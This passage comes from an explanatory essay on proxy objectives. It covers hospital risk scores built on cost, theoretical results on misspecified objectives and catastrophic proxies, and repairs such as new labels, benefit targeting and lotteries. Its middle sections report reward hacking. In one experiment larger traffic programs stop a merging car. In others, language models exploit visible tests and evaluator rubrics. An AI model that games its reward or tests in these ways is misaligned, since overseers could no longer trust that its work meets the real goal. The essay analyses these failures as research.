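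So a more accurate forecast of the label can make decisions worse even when no one is gaming anything. This goes against the simplest version of the measurement reading, which treats the label's error as constant, but it is far from harm that grows without limit.

### The limit on a fixed list

Suppose a care programme has k places, and let b_i be the benefit that patient i would get from one. Any score, good or bad, only chooses k names from the list. Compared with the best possible choice, the loss can't be greater than

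(sum of the k largest b_i) − (sum of the k smallest b_i)

Forecasting cost more accurately cannot push the loss past this limit. If a place in the programme harms nobody, even the worst ranking leaves patients no worse off than they would be without the programme.

A limited loss can still be terrible for the people affected, since a patient who does not receive a liver may die. The formula also covers only one round of decisions. When a system's decisions affect the records used in its next round, as in predictive policing, errors can build up over the years, although the number of officers still caps the harm.

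### When the optimiser can move resources

A machine that can rearrange the world is not limited to such a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. The machine can change all L attributes, but they draw on the same limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

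Their example is a social media feed. Its designer values advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Well-being is hard to measure, so the designer sets the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how the feed changes from an invented starting point, assuming that the machine raises A and B together and that no value can fall below zero.

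| Stage | A and B | C and D | Machine's objective (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. The total value first rises to 20, because the early gains in revenue and quality reduce the rest only slightly, and then falls below its starting level. Someone who saw only the first half would conclude that the objective worked.

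The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Second, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the person, which tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) A machine that pursues the objective for long enough will then take the person's utility below any given level, whichever J attributes the designer chooses and whichever objective that increases with them.

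The proof also assumes that nobody changes the objective during optimisation. In the same model, a machine that wastes no resources improves the outcome at first if its objective covers the attributes the person cares about most at the time. Whether better optimisation helps or harms therefore depends on how far it has already gone.

A hospital risk score meets few of these conditions. It ranks patients using their records, and the ranking affects only how a fixed number of places is allocated among them. It cannot take resources from one part of a patient's life to raise a number in another.

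### How fragile is value?

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider researchers who train a machine until its values closely match human values, then let it optimise the world with more and more power. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it in this way always leads, in the limit, to the state that people value least.

Their small example has two trains and two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. A machine that agreed about the three safe states but gave the crash a value of 1 would choose the crash, even though it was wrong about only one state in four.

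The main result applies to a world that varies continuously. A proxy passes the test if, at a randomly sampled state of the world, the probability that its values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. Cross and colleagues construct one by copying human values almost everywhere and adding a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state. A perfect optimiser will choose that state, even though random checks will almost never land on the spike.

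They point out that such a proxy is "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. The theorem proves only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that probability would require an assumption about which value functions training tends to produce, which the model doesn't include.

The spike would matter much less to a hospital filling, say, five hundred places by score. If the score greatly overrated one healthy patient, that patient would displace the last person who would otherwise have been selected, and the other 499 places would go to the same people as before. An optimiser that looks for the single best state of the world would choose the spike, so the error would determine the whole outcome.

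An objective can fail even if it includes everything people care about. According to Cross and colleagues, *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only objectives that leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues therefore added a model in which the machine's objective includes every attribute but weights them differently from the way people do. For example, the objective of a restaurant's purchasing agent might include both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but give the number of meals so much weight that the agent sacrifices satisfaction entirely. How bad the result can be depends on the worst outcome among those where no attribute can rise without another falling.

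Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a misspecified objective is more dangerous when the agent is more capable. They observe that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was benign, and that designers can usually patch an objective once they see the fault. But a very capable agent can bring about so many different outcomes that nobody can list the bad ones in advance. In their model, an agent acting at random is safe because it can't achieve much, good or bad. They also prove that an agent that optimises an imperfect objective only moderately can do better than one acting at random.

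This argument relies on a strong simplification. The main theorem assumes that an agent told one outcome is good learns nothing about any other outcome, so a designer would have to supply an enormous amount of information. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much more widely than that, and a machine that could do the same might need far less instruction.

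### Experiments with stronger optimisers

The proofs don't show how often ordinary proxies fail. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher numerical reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and an Atari game. They then made the programs more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

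In five of the nine cases, performance on the true reward fell. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the program passed a certain size and began to behave in a qualitatively different way. In the traffic simulator, for example, the true aim included short journeys, but the program was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This kept the many cars on the motorway moving quickly, but the people in the stopped car were stuck.

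In most of the environments, the faulty reward was still positively correlated with the true one, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand could have been reassured. This matters for hospitals too, where cost and illness are correlated.

Under four of the rewards, larger networks did not make the outcome worse. Two of these rewards gave some weight, but too little, to acceleration in traffic and health in the COVID simulator. The other two were in the Atari game. One of them rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks trained on it flew better, survived longer and so scored more points, which was the true aim. But when Pan and colleagues trained an Atari program for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, its true performance rose at first and then fell.

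In the insulin case, whether better optimisation made the outcome worse depends on whose aim counts as the true one. The reward was for reducing medical risk, and larger networks did reduce it, which a doctor might call a success. Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because they took the point of view of a patient short of money, for whom the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits.

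These were small networks in simulators, and results from more recent work with language models are less uniform. *SpecBench* (2026) compares programs that write software and can see some of the tests their code must pass. Both weak and strong models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. All of them scored lower on hidden tests of the same specification, but the stronger models' scores fell less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models. With an improved reward, the rate of hacking was 25.5 per cent in a model with 2 billion parameters and as low as 11.9 per cent in one with 32 billion. Rewards based only on the outcome still pushed the larger model in the wrong direction on average.

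This contradicts the 2022 results less directly than it may seem to. The traffic program could learn only from its reward, whereas a language model can read the specification and work out what the tests are for. *SpecBench* attributes the stronger models' advantage partly to this ability. Using a larger model also differs from training a model for longer on a faulty reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks models during training and reports that, after a certain step, the faulty reward often keeps rising while a clean one falls or levels off. Two of its settings showed no such split, perhaps because the behaviour that would exploit the fault was too rare for the models to discover.

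Scale can still matter, as Pan and colleagues found. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models below a certain size did not hack in its environment. It also distinguishes being able to predict what an evaluator will accept from using that ability to cheat. One version of Llama 3 had the highest prediction score of the models compared, 0.82, but cheated less often than the other models trained to follow instructions.

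### From ranked lists to systems that act

The five deployed systems differ from these programs in what they can do and how they improve. The table compares three of the deployed systems with the 2022 traffic program.

| System | What it chooses | Whether its choices affect later records | Whether training strengthens actions that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cost score | Patients from an existing list | Yes, through the care they get | No |
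| Predictive policing | Districts to patrol | Yes, through what officers find | No |
| Engagement-based feed | Posts that people have written | Yes, through reactions and later posts | Partly, since it learns which posts get reactions |
| Traffic program | How fast a car speeds up or slows down | Yes, at every step | Yes |

The hospital case is good evidence of how the trouble starts in systems that act, because their developers can just as easily choose a plausible proxy and miss the fault when they test accuracy. But it gives no evidence that such a system would find and exploit the gap between cost and need, since the hospital algorithm had no way to search for such a gap.

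The feeds come closer, since people write posts with the ranking in mind and the ranking adjusts to their reactions. The Twitter audit showed that optimising engagement can leave users worse off in some ways, but it compared the ranking only with an unranked feed. That isn't enough to show that outcomes get worse as optimisation improves, and nobody tested whether a stronger engagement model would have done worse.

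None of the five cases compares weak and strong optimisers of the same label in actual use. The closest evidence is the experiment with 150 and 128 predictors, in which the 150-predictor model found fewer high-need patients. This supports the modest claim that better prediction of a biased label can make selection worse, but it does not support a forecast of unlimited harm.

The harm in hospitals was limited because the list and the number of places were fixed, not because the objective was good, so it should not reassure us about other systems. An agent that booked patients' appointments and earned reward for low spending would have neither constraint. It could reduce spending by making appointments hard to get, and next year's records would show low costs for the patients it turned away.

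## Which repair works: a new label, a new goal or no prediction

Suppose a care programme has two places and four patients who could take them. Patients P and Q belong to group A, and R and S belong to group B. The health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on members of group A and $1,000 on members of group B. All the figures are invented, including the number of medical crises a year that a place would prevent.

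| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Yearly cost | Crises prevented by a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 5 | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Q | A | 4 | $8,000 | 0.4 |
| R | B | 7 | $7,000 | 0.5 |
| S | B | 6 | $6,000 | 0.2 |

Different repairs fill the two places with different people:

| How the hospital fills the places | Who gets them | Crises prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost | P and Q | 0.5 |
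| Highest cost, one place for each group | P and R | 0.6 |
| Greatest need (most conditions) | R and S | 0.7 |
| Greatest benefit | Q and R | 0.9 |
| Lottery | Any two | 0.6 on average |

Reserving a place for each group selects R, but it also still selects P, who gains almost nothing. Ranking by need selects the two sickest patients, while ranking by benefit selects Q, the healthiest of the four. Even a lottery does better on average than the cost score.

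This order depends entirely on the assumed benefits. If P and R swapped benefits, ranking by cost would prevent 0.9 crises and ranking by need only 0.3. The example shows that the repairs differ, but it doesn't show which one is right. A real hospital also doesn't know the benefits at the start.

### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis by looking for particular features in an X-ray. Knees with the same grade can hurt by very different amounts, and racial and socioeconomic groups differ in average pain even when their grades are the same. Pierson and colleagues tried using patients' reports of pain as the label instead.

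*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network that predicts the pain score for each knee from X-rays. The researchers trained it on images from 2,877 people and checked it on another 1,295, all from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features of the kind radiologists look for.

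To measure the disparity between two groups, the researchers asked how much pain differed at the same severity. In a simple form,

pain = a + b × severity + d × group

where "group" is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and d is the disparity. If the severity measure misses something that causes more pain in one group, that pain ends up in d.

According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted reported pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity. Suppose one group reports ten points more pain than another. If radiologists' grades account for one point of that gap, the unexplained part, d, is nine points, and a measure that accounts for five times as much reduces d to five.

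Some of the improvement in prediction was to be expected, because the researchers trained and tested the network on the same kind of pain score. The result on disparity is more informative. The network predicted pain from the X-rays, so it probably found physical signs of pain that the grades leave out, although it might also have picked up signs of a patient's race. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as new because Pierson and colleagues built the algorithm to remedy a disparity, not just detect one.

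Reported pain is a good label for identifying who is suffering, but a weaker one for choosing whom to operate on, since surgery wouldn't help every painful knee. The comparison used existing records, as did the manufacturer's test in which a combined label removed 84 per cent of the measured gap in the hospital algorithm. Both experiments show that a new label changes who ranks highly, but neither followed patients to see whether they became healthier after their doctors switched to it.

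A new label can also repeat the fault of the old one. To build models of diabetes risk, Coots and colleagues combined blood tests done as part of a survey with people's answers about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. With the answers alone, the models would have predicted diagnosis more than disease and could have underestimated the risk in groups with less access to care. Diagnosis codes in hospital records have the same problem, which pain scores collected by a research study largely avoid.

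### Targeting the people a programme would help

Even a perfect measure of need doesn't show how much a patient would gain from help. Researchers can estimate the gain by assigning help at random and comparing patients who got it with those who didn't.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used such an experiment in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* to compare ways of choosing whom to help. American students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, an organisation that applies behavioural science, sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen students who had not yet renewed. The messages told students how long the form takes, where to get help and whether their form was still missing.

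The 2017 trial sent the extra messages to half of 25,167 students at three community colleges. By the priority deadline of 30 June, 43 per cent of the students who got the messages had filed, compared with 37 per cent of the others.

Let Y(1) be 1 if a student would file on time with the messages and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same without them. The average effect on students with characteristics x is

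τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Athey and colleagues estimated this with a causal forest, a program that builds 3,000 decision trees. Each tree divides students into subgroups so that the effect of the messages differs as much as possible from one subgroup to another. To estimate the effect on a given student, the program takes students who often fall into the same subgroup as that student and compares those who got the messages with those who didn't.

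The researchers then worked out how many students would have filed if the university had messaged only the half chosen by each rule. They could do this from the existing data because messages had been assigned at random, so for every rule, some students had already received the treatment it would have given them. They tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it. The table shows what share of the gain from messaging everyone each rule would have achieved.

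| Which half gets the messages | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file without them | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Students with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | About 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, according to a simple formula | About 75% |

Many organisations predict who is most at risk and help those people. Here that rule did worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think a text message was unlikely to change the minds of students who were very unlikely to file. Some had already dropped out of college, and the messages had less effect on those students.

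The simple formula did best. It assumes that the messages add the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds of filing:

P(files) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α(x) + βT)))

T is 1 for a student who gets the messages and 0 otherwise, and α(x) reflects how likely the student is to file without them. With an invented β of 0.3, the messages raise a 5 per cent chance of filing to 6.6 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 57.4 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance to 96.2 per cent. Students in the middle gain the most, so under this formula they get messages first.

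Targeting the students who were already *most* likely to file also worked well. Before the experiment, it was plausible to start with either the most or the least likely filers, and only the random assignment showed which was better. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from marketing. Ascarza (2018) found that a company trying to keep its customers did considerably worse when it targeted those most likely to leave than when it targeted those its offer was most likely to persuade.

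The student result may not carry over to a hospital. A text message is a weak form of help, and an adviser who sat down with each student might do most for those least likely to file. A nurse who visits a very sick patient is more like the adviser. But in a hospital too, risk can be such a poor guide to benefit that targeting by risk is worse than choosing at random, and a forecast of risk alone won't show whether this is the case.

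Estimating benefit is also much harder than predicting risk. The university's experiment was large, but it was designed to measure average effects, and its estimates for different kinds of student were noisy. In simulations with half as many students, the causal forest did comparatively worse when effects varied little between students. A hospital with a few hundred places would have far less data.

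The researchers still had to choose an outcome. They counted students who filed by the priority deadline, which was not binding, so a student who filed in June instead of July because of the messages counted as a success. A hospital that measured benefit by money saved would be using the old label again in a different form.

Some people would object to ranking by benefit even if the estimates were perfect. In the four-patient example, Q gets a place ahead of S, who has two more chronic conditions. Athey and colleagues mention work in development economics that describes this as a choice between "impact" and "deprivation". Someone who thinks the sickest people should be helped first will choose S, and an experiment can only measure how many more crises result from that choice.

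### Priorities in the loss function

Another repair keeps the label and changes how training weights mistakes. If a model misses a case of pneumonia, the patient may die, whereas a false alarm is usually only an inconvenience. Developers therefore often change the loss function to give missed cases more weight. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested whether this helps.

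A common loss for models of this kind is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The weighted version multiplies the loss by w whenever the patient has pneumonia. Suppose that what the model has learned from an X-ray justifies a probability q of pneumonia. The output that makes the weighted loss smallest is then

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 99, a patient whose real probability of pneumonia is 5 per cent gets an output of 84 per cent. At 20 per cent the output is 96 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 99 per cent. Because all three outputs are high, learning to tell these patients apart reduces the training loss only a little. The weights make the model flag patients often enough, as the developers wanted, but they also make training less effective at teaching it what pneumonia looks like.

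The developers could instead train the model without weights and apply the formula to its outputs afterwards. If they only need a yes-or-no answer, they could flag every patient with a probability above 1 per cent. When a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm from flagging a patient at 1 per cent equals the expected harm from not flagging them.

Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with adjustment afterwards on chest X-rays and on standard collections of small photographs. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and trained the models five times with each method. The table shows the average improvement from adjusting afterwards.

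| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Improvement in final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | None |
| Cats (photographs) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (photographs) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Models trained without the priorities achieved a lower weighted loss than models trained to reduce it. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models beat the best of the five weighted ones. The final decisions improved less, because a more accurate probability changes a decision only if it moves a case across the decision threshold.

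Developers still have reason to account for priorities, either during training or afterwards. When Autor and colleagues trained models without the weights and made no later adjustment, the models did significantly worse on the weighted measures than those trained with weights. Weighted training might still be best for some tasks, since it strengthens the training signal when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The experiments covered only image classification and did not address fairness or changes in the population.

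Such weights can't correct a bad label. If the hospital treated missing a high-cost patient as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the model would flag more people as expensive, but it would still rank Q above R, who is sicker and costs less.

The finding matters more once the label is right, because it supports keeping the forecast separate from the judgement about which mistakes are worse. A hospital that changes its view of how bad false alarms are can then move a threshold without retraining the model, and outsiders can see where the threshold is.

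### The case for giving up prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that any of these repairs goes far enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an organisation uses the prediction to make a decision about them. The hospital cost score, the Allegheny child welfare tool and COMPAS all fit the definition. PredPol doesn't, because it chooses places for the police to patrol.

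From 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues drew up a list of 47 possible examples. They then examined eight of the most consequential ones against seven objections:

1. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may be right that a student is about to leave, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city.
2. The label may differ from the target, as cost differed from need.
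3. The training data may come from different people or conditions. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions before trial, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
4. Much of what happens in people's lives is hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, and a simple formula with two facts did about as well.
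5. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a calibrated system can't give them equal false positive rates. Adjusting the statistics also does nothing about the causes of the difference.
6. People need a way to contest mistakes, and providing one uses up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the system. Under a proposed score for allocating donated kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after them.

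A new label addresses only the second of these objections, and estimating benefit addresses mainly the first. A hospital with a perfect measure of need would still have to consider the other six, so the objections seriously challenge the view that the label was the whole problem.

The evidence for the seven objections is uneven. Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems against each objection and rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including five of the seven for Optum's Impact Pro, the hospital algorithm. They say that such a rating often reflects companies' secrecy and a lack of research rather than weak evidence. But they picked the eight systems for their high stakes, wide use and good documentation, so the pattern may not hold for prediction systems in general. A system can also have all seven faults and still make better decisions than whatever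 it replaced.

Critics have so far had to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should fall on the developer instead, and that everyone should treat such a system as illegitimate by default until its developer has shown how it avoids the seven flaws. They supply 27 questions for this purpose. In the milder abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

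They don't ask for the same justification for every system. One that chooses who sees holiday advertisements needs very little. They ask for more when a government runs the system, people can't go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes a burden such as detention. A system that allocates places in a care programme offers an opportunity, so on that count it needs less justification than one used to jail people, though a place may matter a great deal to someone who is very ill.

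If a system fails the test, an organisation might make the resource less scarce so that it no longer has to choose who gets it. If that isn't possible, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The student experiment gives this some support, since messaging a random half of the students worked better than messaging the half with the highest predicted risk. But it worked less well than messaging those with the largest estimated effects, so the result favours a lottery only over predictions of the wrong target.

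Another alternative is to use broad categories, as American states did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. Older people came before younger ones because age strongly predicted the risk of death. Health-care workers were also among the first, partly because of that risk and partly because people thought they deserved priority for the danger they had faced. A model that ranked everyone by risk of death would have left out the second reason. The categories were also simple enough for the public to debate them and estimate when their turn would come.

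### The proxies that people use

If a hospital stops using its prediction score, somebody still has to choose the patients. The best reply to Wang and colleagues is that the people and rules that prediction replaces also rely on proxies, often unwritten ones.

Wang and colleagues report much of this case themselves, summarising an argument by Johnson and Zhang about the rules governments use to allocate welfare. Officials start with a vague idea of who deserves help, then pick facts that seem relevant, such as income and number of children, and set a cutoff for each. The poverty cutoff is a proxy for deserving help, just as cost is a proxy for need. Governments rarely test whether such rules achieve their aim, and well-organised groups can get their own category added. The vaccine categories were also imperfect proxies, since a healthy 75-year-old may have been at less risk than a sick 60-year-old.

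Individual judgement is also expensive and inconsistent, and people can exercise it without saying what they are trying to achieve. It can depend on a patient's earlier access to care, too. Coots and colleagues describe research on hospital admissions that doctors decided without a cost score. One of the strongest predictors of admission to the cardiology service was whether the patient had recently seen an outpatient cardiologist at the same hospital, and Black patients were less likely to have done so.

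Such choices can distort the data used to train later models. One widely used score predicts which patients with heart failure will die in hospital, a label that leaves little room for dispute. In its training data, Black patients unexpectedly died less often than others. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in the data may have had better access to care, and so lower risk, than Black patients with heart failure in general. They warn that the score might underestimate the risk for Black patients at hospitals that mainly serve poor people. A better label wouldn't help here, because the suspected problem is which patients were included in the data.

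In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had the final say over most places in the programme and hardly changed its racial make-up. The doctors had seen the scores, so this doesn't test their unaided judgement, but it does make it harder to assume that a hospital would do better by handing the whole decision back to them.

A fair comparison has to consider everyone affected, as a dispute over hip and knee replacements shows. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so you need only a forecast to decide whether to carry one. For surgery, they propose predicting which Medicare patients would die within one to twelve months of a joint replacement, too soon to benefit much from it. Giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512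 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four people would lose an operation because of a wrong prediction. That is a serious loss for those patients, but each operation would go to someone else who is also waiting in pain and has a lower risk of death. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much both groups stand to gain and how well doctors choose between them now.

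Their other objection is stronger. The proposal relies on a model that predicts death, and assumes that everybody with the same risk of dying benefits equally from surgery. But a patient who survives the year may have had severe complications, and another may accept a high risk for the chance of walking without pain. Surgery therefore differs from the umbrella example, because a prediction alone isn't enough to decide who should have it. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case in which a prediction was enough to identify the best decision.

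Defenders of prediction can still point out that a score is easier to inspect and correct than a doctor's habits. The manufacturer could retrain the hospital algorithm on a different label, but nobody can retrain several hundred doctors in the same way. Wang and colleagues accept that formal systems can make discrimination more visible. They worry that such a system locks in one definition of fairness and applies it everywhere, when people ought to keep discussing what fairness requires.

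As a middle course, a hospital could use a formula that people can work out by hand, which would give consistent decisions that patients can check and dispute. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that well-designed formulas of this kind are about as accurate as machine learning in a range of tasks. The hospital would still have to choose whether the formula should track cost, need or benefit, but more people could understand the choice.

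A lottery could help with that choice. The hospital could set a minimum level of need and give a fifth of its places by lottery to patients who meet it. The patients who lose would form a fair comparison group, because they would differ from the winners only by chance. After a year, the hospital could compare the two groups to estimate how many crises the programme prevents, and for which kinds of patient. These estimates could replace the invented benefits in the four-patient example. With only a hundred lottery places a year, the overall estimate would be rough at first, and the estimates for particular kinds of patient would take much longer to become useful.
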